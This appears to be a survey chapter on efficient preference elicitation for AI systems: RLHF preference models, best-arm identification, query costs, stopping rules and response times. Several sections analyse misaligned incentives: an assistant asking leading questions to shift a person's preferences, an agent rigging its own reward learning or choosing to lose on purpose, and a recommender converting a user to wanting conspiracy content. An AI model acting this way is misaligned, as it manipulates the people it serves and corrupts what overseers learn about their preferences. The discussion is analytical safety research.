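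Most RLHF algorithms assume that people prefer the path with the higher partial return, meaning the total reward collected along it. A rival model assumes that people prefer the path with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to optimal. The two models can predict different preferences. For example, a path that picks up a coin but leads away from the destination may have a higher partial return than one that heads straight there, but it has more regret.

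The researchers tried to move people towards either the partial return model or the regret model in three ways. They displayed each path's partial return or regret, taught people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to favour partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to favour regret.

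In a version of the game where tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place, the study also used a third model, change in expected return, which adds the reward expected after a path ends to the reward collected along it. The question for this model was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

| Intervention | Target | People (intervention/control) | Did answers move towards the target? | Learned reward |
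| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display | Partial return | 39/42 | yes | better |
| Display | Regret | 43/42 | yes | better |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | yes | worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | yes | better |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10/10 | yes | better |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10/10 | no | better |
| Question | Partial return | 9/9 | yes, slightly | better |
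| Question | Regret | 9/9 | not significantly | better |
| Question, game with tunnels | Expected return | 10/10 | not significantly | better |
| Question, game with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | not significantly | mixed |

People's answers can clearly be influenced, but not reliably in the intended direction. The question meant to favour expected return had a significant effect only in the direction of regret. The evidence about learned rewards is weaker than the evidence about answers, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared performance curves without significance tests. In one case the learned reward improved although the answers had not changed, so some of the other improvements may also be due to chance. Training people to use partial return led to worse rewards, although the researchers conclude that all the training led to better ones. They attribute the worse rewards to a problem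 with learning from that model. The tests on the answers compare single judgments, up to 50 from each person, which probably makes the effects look more certain than they are.

The experimenters had told everyone the scoring rules, so the participants' goals were fixed and the interventions could change only how people expressed them. An assistant helping with a real choice can't be sure that the person's goals will stay fixed. It could teach the flat-hunter to score each flat the way its linear model does, by adding up separate marks for quiet and nearness. The answers would then fit the model well even if the person cares about nearness only when the flat is quiet enough to sleep in. Without the training, a poor fit might have revealed that the model lacked a feature.

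### People who learn from what they are shown

To learn what people like, a system sometimes has to help them find out. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommender system whose user starts with no opinions. The system proposes one option at a time. If the user accepts, they experience it and update their estimate of its value, but the system observes only that they accepted. The options' true values never change, so asking affects the user only by informing them.

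The user keeps a confidence interval for each option i:

average experience of i ± √( 2α log(ρn) / nᵢ )

Here nᵢ is the number of times the user has accepted option i, and n is the number of times they have accepted any option. A user with a higher α is more willing to explore, and ρ allows for changes in the user's confidence. The user rejects an option only when its whole interval lies below another option's interval.

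This makes identification much slower. In the standard model, a learner that needs more certainty can demand stronger evidence before it stops, and the number of queries grows only with log(1/δ). Here the evidence passes through the user's own intervals, and the system can't make those more cautious. An interval of this width misses the true value with probability of at most about 2/(ρn)^α. With K options, the probability that any interval misses falls to δ only when

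n = (1/ρ) · (2K/δ)^(1/α)

For two playlists and a user with α and ρ both equal to 1, that means 80 accepted songs for δ = 0.05, 400 for δ = 0.01 and 4,000 for δ = 0.001. Over the same range, log(1/δ) only rises from 3.0 to 6.9. Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better, because the number of accepted recommendations has to grow almost as fast as (1/δ)^(1/α). So many are needed because the first few songs from the better playlist may happen to be poor. The user then begins to reject songs from that playlist, and rejected songs can't correct the mistake.

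Their algorithm, BAIR, therefore builds up the user's experience before eliminating any options. It proposes the same option until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next, continuing this way until the user has accepted enough recommendations. After that, it keeps proposing the option with the fewest acceptances and permanently drops any option the user rejects. In simulations with 100 options and δ = 0.01, BAIR took about 20,300 recommendations and found the best option essentially every time. Track-and-Stop, which treats acceptances as if they were stationary rewards, took about 27,500 and was wrong in 7% of cases.

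The simulated users followed the model exactly, and real ones may be more or less patient. With α = 2, nine accepted songs would be enough instead of the 80, although telling the playlists apart afterwards would take longer. A system can avoid most of the problem by asking people to rate each song after hearing it, because the ratings then measure the experiences themselves and the standard theory applies again. The timing of the question matters more than the number of questions, because people can report on the playlists after hearing ten songs from each but can only guess before hearing any.

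### The incentive to widen gaps

The number of questions needed grows as one over the square of the gap, so an assistant can finish sooner by widening the gap. Choosing between flats a and c, which differ by 0.3, took 738 questions with the best design. Suppose the assistant asks leading questions about miserable commutes, which raise the weight the person gives to nearness from 0.4 to 0.55. Flat c then leads by 0.6, and 185 questions are enough, a quarter as many.

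Leading questions about noise would shorten the process just as much. If they raised the weight of quiet from 0.5 to 1.4, flat a would lead by 0.6, and 185 questions would again be enough. By the theory's measure, the two assistants are equally efficient, and four times as efficient as an honest one, although they recommend different flats. Both also keep the guaranteed 5% error rate, because delta-correctness compares the recommendation with the weights behind the answers, which the questions have altered. The "best" flat is now the one that fits what the questions led the person to say, even if it isn't the one they wanted before.

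A company that tests two wordings and keeps the one that lets its assistant finish sooner will tend to select the more leading one, even if nobody intends this. Measuring quality by agreement between labelers has the same weakness, because a question that pushes everyone in one direction makes them agree more. An automated questioner could also find such wordings by trial and error. Russo and colleagues trained theirs on simulated problems, in which no question can change the hidden answer, but a system trained to shorten conversations with real people would be rewarded for any question that changed theirs.

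Companies can guard against this by assigning wordings to people at random and comparing the estimated weights as well as the number of questions each wording needs. If the faster wording also gives different average weights, some of its speed may come from influencing people. This comparison isn't possible with a single person, because they will have already answered the first wording when they hear the second.

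### Learning that the learner can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal account of this incentive. They consider an agent that learns its goal while already acting on it. A learning process is a rule that turns the agent's whole history of actions and observations into probabilities for different reward functions. They define two properties that such a process should have:

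- It is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over what might happen, is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise it is *riggable*.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world fix the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since the chance of "banker" is one half with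 either parent. But it's still influenceable, because the choice of parent determines the goal whenever they disagree.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play white or black in a chess game, depending on a coin toss, and get a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Whether or not it does this, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a win by white, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

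The researchers simulated the career example on a small grid, where each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. When the agent knew that its mother would say "banker", it still went to ask her, because only her actual answer could set its goal. It earned 9.5 instead of the 9.9 available by going straight to the money. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and went for the money, because banking counted as half its goal as long as it didn't ask. An assistant with a similar interest in the result might ask questions whose answers it already knows and avoid those whose answers would make its task harder.

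Best-arm identification treats θ as a fact about the person that questions can't change, so it assumes the learning process is uninfluenceable. Leading questions make the process riggable, meaning that the assistant can push the result in a direction it chooses. The proposed remedy is to define the goal by what the assistant would have learned under some fixed default behaviour. For the flat-hunter, the target could be the weights they would have given in a neutral questionnaire written in advance. Leading questions would then gain the assistant nothing, because they can't change how the person would have answered that questionnaire.

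The drawback is that designers must settle a lot beforehand, including the default and exactly what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The choice of default also determines what counts as correct. On the grid, the default was to ask the mother, and the researchers scored all the agents by her answer, so an agent that asked the father did badly whenever the parents disagreed. A default questionnaire also rules out helpful influence along with harmful influence. If the assistant's questions reminded the person of the year above the bar, the target would still be the 0.5 they would have reported without remembering it.

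### Which version of the person counts

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should aim for when it can change people. In their model, θ stands for a person's whole state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences, and each action can change both θ and the outside world. A system influences the person if the probabilities of the ways θ could develop differ from what they would have been had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every best way of pursuing it influences the person.

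Informing someone is also influence under this definition, since beliefs are part of θ. Reminding the flat-hunter of the bar and frightening them with barking dogs both count. We can therefore use the definition to detect that a question has had an effect, but not to judge whether the effect was good.

One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he did. The first one costs the system 100 points by Bob's current standards, and each later one earns 100 points by his new standards. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as they come in gains by converting him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and none avoids both harmful influence and excessive caution:

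| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | it can pay to make them easier to please |
| Final reward | the person at the end | their earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | it can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | the person they would have become without the system | the system can't help them improve on that |
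| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, with no influence allowed | often little is left for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | the person now, one step ahead | immediate influence can still pay, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one version that the designers choose | the designers have to know which is right |
| Unambiguous desirability | every version the person could become | often only doing nothing is allowed |

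The last of these is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It calls a system's behaviour unambiguously desirable if every reachable version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among the behaviours that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved on for one version without making another worse off. They don't present this as a full solution. If only inaction passes, they suggest reconsidering whether to build the system at all. Otherwise, they see a trade-off between this caution and a deliberate judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

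Suppose the person lives in flat b, which is worth 0.4 to them whether quiet has a weight of 0.5 or 0.9. Flats a and c are both better than b under either weight, so the rule allows the assistant to recommend either. It doesn't rank a against c, because c is better under the lower weight and a under the higher. If the person already lives in flat a, moving to c would gain them 0.3 under the lower weight but lose them 0.1 under the higher, so the rule doesn't allow the assistant to recommend the move. This holds even if the assistant never asks about noise, because such questions could have turned the person into someone who would regret moving.

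## What does a question cost, and when should the asking stop?

An assistant needs 30 questions to choose between flats a and b, and 738 to choose between a and c. Best-arm identification aims to minimize the number of questions, but it counts them all equally, however much effort each one takes to answer. It also doesn't account for whether a better decision is worth that many questions.

This leaves out much of what people mind about being questioned. Questions take time, and developers have to pay labelers for it. Some take more thought than others, especially the comparisons between closely matched options that the theory favours. A question about someone's health or income can be unwelcome even if it takes two seconds to answer. Tiring questions also make later answers less reliable.

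### Dividing questions between a cheap option and an expensive one

Suppose the person can rate a flat only by visiting it. Flat a is next door, so a visit takes one minute, while flat b is across town and takes 25. Each rating has a standard deviation of 1. After nₐ visits to a and n_b visits to b, the estimated difference between the flats has variance 1/nₐ + 1/n_b, and the visits have taken nₐ + 25n_b minutes.

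One more visit to flat a lowers the variance by about 1/nₐ² and takes cₐ minutes. In the best plan, an extra minute has to be equally useful at either flat, because otherwise it would pay to move time from one to the other:

1 / (cₐnₐ²) = 1 / (c_b n_b²)

The number of visits to each flat should therefore be proportional to one over the square root of the time each visit takes. A visit to flat b takes 25 times as long as a visit to flat a, so flat b gets a fifth as many visits. Reaching a variance of V then takes (√cₐ + √c_b)²/V, or 36/V minutes. Equal numbers of visits would take 2(cₐ + c_b)/V, or 52/V minutes, so the unequal split saves 31% of the time.

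For a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, visiting the two flats equally often takes 59 visits to each and 25.6 hours in total. Making 177 visits to a and 35 to b takes 17.7 hours. This faster plan needs 212 ratings instead of 118, so it is much worse by the usual measure of sample complexity.

With two options, this rule can never cut the total time by more than half, however unequal the visit times, but changing the question can save much more. Thirty direct questions about quiet would replace all these visits and be the better choice unless each question took more than 36 minutes.

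When two questions measure the same thing, the more efficient one has the lower product of minutes per answer and variance. A question that takes ten minutes and has a standard deviation of 1 has a product of 10. A vaguer question that takes 30 seconds and has a standard deviation of 3 has a product of 4.5, so asking it repeatedly gives the same precision in less than half the time. This holds only if the quick answers are right on average.

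### Algorithms that count costs

Kanarios, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification*, prove that the square-root rule is the best possible for two options with normal noise. For small δ, every delta-correct procedure has an expected cost of at least about

2(√c₁ + √c₂)² / Δ² · log(1/δ)

Their learner doesn't need to know the costs beforehand. It observes the cost of each query along with the answer and uses the averages so far. Their main algorithm, CTAS, adapts Track-and-Stop to costs and matches the lower bound as δ approaches zero. A simpler algorithm, Chernoff Overlap, applies the square-root rule to the options not yet ruled out. In their simulations, it performed about as well as CTAS with 3% to 5% of the computing time.

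In one example, three options have average rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and query costs of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Ordinary Track-and-Stop gives the first two options 46% of the queries each and the third 8%. CTAS gives them 23%, 72% and 5%. The second option gets about three times as many queries as the first, consistent with the square-root rule for a tenfold difference in cost. The third costs the least to query, but its average reward is so far below the others that more queries about it would be of little use.

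*Cost-Aware Optimal Pairwise Pure Exploration* (2025) extends this theory to other goals, such as ranking all the options, and to queries that cost nothing. Because it allows free queries, it can treat regret as a kind of query cost, where pulling the best arm is free.

Averaging past costs works for time, which is fairly predictable, but less well for distress, because an assistant may discover that a question is painful only by asking it. *No Price Tags?* (2025) studies a learner that discovers each query's cost only after making the query, and compares the learner's total cost with that of an ideal strategy given every cost from the start.

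### Costs of comparisons

The cost of comparing two options can depend on both. *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) considers a developer who wants to find the language model that people prefer. Each model has a known cost per answer, and a comparison costs the sum for the two models. The preferred model is the Condorcet winner, which beats every other model more often than not.

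A model can be ruled out by showing that it loses to one other model, even if that model isn't the best. Suppose the best model costs 19 per answer and two weaker ones, b and c, cost 1 each. Model c loses to the best model 70% of the time and to b 65% of the time. Comparing c with the best model is more informative but costs ten times as much, so ruling out c by comparing it with b costs less than a fifth as much overall. The algorithm uses the answers so far to estimate the most efficient opponent for each model. On data from Chatbot Arena, it consistently cost less than Track-and-Stop run without accounting for costs. These costs cover only generating the answers, though, and people may take just as long to read a cheap model's answers.

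In *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose between asking for a rating of one option and asking for a comparison of two, with a known cost for each type of query. Both types of answer depend on the same hidden weights, so the algorithm can combine them in one estimate. In simulations where one type of query cost up to three times as much as the other, the cost-aware version shifted towards the less costly type and had a lower total cost.

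Zeng and colleagues note that their guarantee may fail if ratings and comparisons reflect different preferences. The casino gamblers showed such a difference when they chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. An algorithm that mixed the two formats could recommend either bet, depending on which format was cheaper.

*QUIVER* (2026) also chooses between two types of preference question by dividing the expected value of each by its cost. One type asks the person to choose between two outcomes, and the other asks them to adjust one of the objectives. The cost ratio, taken from earlier research, is 1.15, so the adjustment question has to provide at least 15% more information to be worth asking. In the simulations it provided about twice as much, so it remained the better choice until it cost about twice as much as the other type.

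### When the answer is worth less than the questions

These methods reduce the number of questions needed to reach a given confidence, but they keep asking until they reach it. The closer two options are in value, the more questions that takes, even though a wrong choice loses less. If flats a and b differed by only 0.05, the formula that gave 30 questions about quiet would give about 2,950. At ten seconds each, that is more than eight hours of questions to avoid a loss of 0.05. With a gap of 0.005, it would take a hundred times as many questions to avoid a tenth of the loss.

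The standard reply is to accept any option within some tolerance ε of the best. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, about 184 questions are enough, however close the flats are. If one flat is better by more than 0.2, the assistant will pick it with at least 95% probability. If the difference is smaller, either flat is acceptable.

Someone has to choose the tolerance ε in advance, in the units of the person's values. This is awkward if the answers are comparisons, because a small gap in value and noisy answers can look the same. The same tolerance also requires 184 questions whether each takes a second or an hour.

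### Weighing the loss against the cost

Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, put the two on one scale. Their procedure has no fixed error rate or budget. It tries to minimise

expected loss from the final choice + c · expected number of queries

where c is the cost of one query in units of the loss. In one version the loss is 1 for any wrong option, and in the other it is the gap between the chosen option and the best one.

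In the second version, suppose that asking a thousand questions is as bad for the flat-hunter as ending up in a flat one point worse, so c = 0.001. Asking 2,950 questions would then lose the flat-hunter 2.95 points to avoid a loss of 0.05. If the assistant knew the size of the gap but not which flat was better, its best plan for a gap of 0.5 would be to ask roughly 19 questions and accept a 1.5% risk of choosing the worse flat. For a gap of 0.05, even the first question would bring no net benefit, so the assistant might as well toss a coin.

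Harding and Kandasamy prove that this change happens when the gap is about (σ²c)^(1/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the flat-hunter, this is 0.1. When the gap is smaller than this, no procedure can reduce the combined loss to less than half the loss from guessing.

Since the gap is unknown in practice, their algorithm, DBCARE, limits how often it asks about each option. It asks about the surviving options in turn, drops any that is clearly behind, and recommends the leader when it reaches the limit. With two options, the limit is about 0.55(σ/c)^(2/3) ratings of each, or 55 ratings of each flat here. That makes at most about 110 ratings in total, whereas being 95% sure would take 11,800 for a gap of 0.05. However, if the flats' average ratings lie between 0 and 1, DBCARE drops a flat only if it trails by at least about 0.92, even after 55 ratings of each, so it will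 nearly always reach the limit.

In simulations with c = 0.0001, every method with a fixed budget or error rate did badly for some gaps. A budget of 10 queries was too small for moderate gaps, and a budget of 500 wasted queries on large gaps. Methods with a fixed error rate used too many queries when the gap was small. DBCARE did well for all the gaps. The tradeoff is that it is not delta-correct, so it can be wrong nearly half the time when two options are almost equal.

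DBCARE requires values for σ, c and the range of the average rewards. c is one of the person's preferences, because only the flat-hunter can judge how many minutes of questions a better flat is worth. A rough estimate of c is enough, since overestimating it by a factor of eight only divides the limit by four. The assistant could also show its current recommendation and let the person decide whether to continue.

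### The value of one more answer

A Bayesian assistant starts with a probability distribution over the person's weights and updates it after each answer. It can calculate how much another answer would improve the choice on average. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies this idea to people searching documents, where another observation is worthwhile only while its expected value exceeds its cost. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses the same balance for assistants that ask questions, and points out that an answer has no positive value as information if it can't change what the assistant does afterward.

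An assistant that looks only one answer ahead can stop too early. Suppose it began with no idea how much quiet matters, and after ten questions it estimates flat a's lead at 0.2. One more answer is unlikely to reverse that lead, so its expected value is only 0.0006 points, less than its cost of 0.001. But ten more answers together have an expected value of 0.023 points and cost 0.010. The assistant should therefore estimate the value of a batch of questions before deciding to stop.

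This method needs the starting distribution and a cost for each question in the same units as the loss. If most people care about quiet, the assistant may recommend the quiet flat after one or two questions, or none. That can be the best policy on average and still fail the few people who don't mind noise.

*VISTA* (2026), a method that infers people's values from a few survey answers, decides when to stop without putting a number on the burden of a question. It estimates how much each remaining question would reveal about the person's answers to a set of target items. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a fixed fraction of what the best first question was expected to reveal, so the number of questions varies from person to person. But the fraction is arbitrary, and information about someone's answers isn't always useful for the decision at hand.

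### How long a session should last

The cost of a question also depends on when in a session it comes. Suppose the t-th answer has an error variance of 1 + 0.05t because people gradually tire, and finding and instructing a new person costs as much as 10 queries. The information in an answer is one over its variance, so a session of T questions gives, per unit of cost,

Σₜ 1/(1 + 0.05t) / (10 + T)

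where the sum runs from 1 to T.

| Questions in the session | Information per unit of cost |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.44 |
| 23 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.32 |

Short sessions use too much of the budget on recruitment, and long ones use too much of it on questioning tired people. The best length is about 23 questions, but any length from 15 to 40 gives a result within about 5% of the best. Without fatigue, the formula would be T/(10 + T), which keeps rising with T, so a longer session would always be better.

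These numbers are illustrative, and the best length depends heavily on them. It falls to 10 questions if a new person costs as much as 2 queries, and rises to about 60 if a new person costs as much as 50, as a scarce specialist might. The calculation also assumes the analyst gives late answers less weight. If all answers count equally, the best length is 20.

If each person's errors are correlated, shorter sessions are better even when nobody gets tired, because bringing in new labelers partly offsets the correlation. If that correlation is 0.1 and recruiting a labeler costs as much as asking 10 questions, the best session length is nine or ten questions.

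An assistant with only one person to ask can't replace them, but it can continue another day. The fixed cost is then the trouble of arranging another session. If a night's rest restores the person's precision, each session of 23 questions gives as much information as 15 answers from a rested person. The 738 questions for choosing between flats a and c would take 49 such sessions, which is another reason to settle for less certainty.

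### Response times as a free signal

Instead of asking more questions, an assistant can record how long each answer takes. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) does this for comparisons, using a model from psychology called the drift-diffusion model. While a person thinks, evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations. It drifts towards the better option at a rate u, the difference in value between the two. The person answers when the evidence reaches a threshold a in either direction, so a more cautious person has a higher a. The model gives

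P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au))

average decision time = (a/u) · tanh(au)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a scale factor of 2a. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, so people decide faster when the difference is large. For a person with a = 1, the formulas give:

| Difference in value, u | Picks the better option | Average decision time (seconds) | Value of an answer with its time, in answers without |
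| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

The last column follows from the paper's variance formulas when every question has the same difference in value. Response times help most on easy questions because the choices reveal little. Someone who answers 20 questions will probably pick the better option every time whether u is 2 or 3, but they will answer noticeably faster if u is 3. When the options are nearly equal, the choices vary enough to show how close they are, so the times add almost nothing.

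In a linear model, easy comparisons can help with the hard part of best-arm identification, which is separating options that are close in value. Easy comparisons also reveal the weights, which the assistant can then use to judge the close options.

To estimate the weights, the researchers code each choice as +1 or −1. The average choice divided by the average decision time then equals u/a, so they compute this ratio for each question and fit the weights by least squares. The unknown a scales all the weights equally, so it doesn't affect which option is best.

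The experiments set the budget in seconds rather than queries, so slow answers use up more of it. They used three datasets of real choices: 42 people choosing between gambles with food as the prize, 31 people saying whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a fixed one, and 39 people choosing between two snacks. Using response times reduced the rate of wrong recommendations consistently on all three. A rival method that concentrated on close comparisons did worse than both the new method and the ordinary design without response times. It had to guess which comparisons were close, and people take longer to answer close ones.

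The researchers fitted the model to each person and simulated new answers from it, so the simulated people followed the model exactly. Real labelers may be slow because they are checking their phones, and the paper warns that such distractions may make response times unreliable in crowdsourcing. In these datasets, people took under a second on average to see the options and respond, not counting the time they spent deciding. A labeler comparing two long chatbot replies may spend minutes reading, and the length of the replies could hide the effect of preference on response time.

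Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, show that for linear rewards, the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are used. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover the average preference of a mixed group of anonymous labelers, which choices alone may misrepresent. According to the paper, the standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times, although recording them would take little effort.

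### What developers pay for labels

Few prices for preference labels are public. AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, cites estimates of several dollars for one high-quality comparison, and more when the labeler needs expertise in a field such as medicine or law. Yan and colleagues paid crowd workers 36 cents per judgment, but their text passages were easier to judge than specialist answers.

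Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The vendor typically delivers the data in weekly batches over six weeks, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. At $5 per comparison, such a contract would buy 100,000 comparisons. If a quarter of them were unusable, each usable one would cost $6.67.

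The blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as the marginal computing cost of training frontier models. It also estimates that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. These figures are two years old and cover more than preference comparisons, so they don't show what developers spend on comparisons now.

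Even at these prices, a close comparison can be worth settling when the result affects many people. Detecting a lead of 0.05 takes about 11,800 independent comparisons, which would cost $59,000 at $5 each. That would be absurd for one person's choice of flat, but for a language model with a million users it is about six cents per user. These figures include only the developer's payments. If labelers have to read distressing material, their distress is also a reason to ask fewer questions, and a developer who counts only the payments will ask too many.
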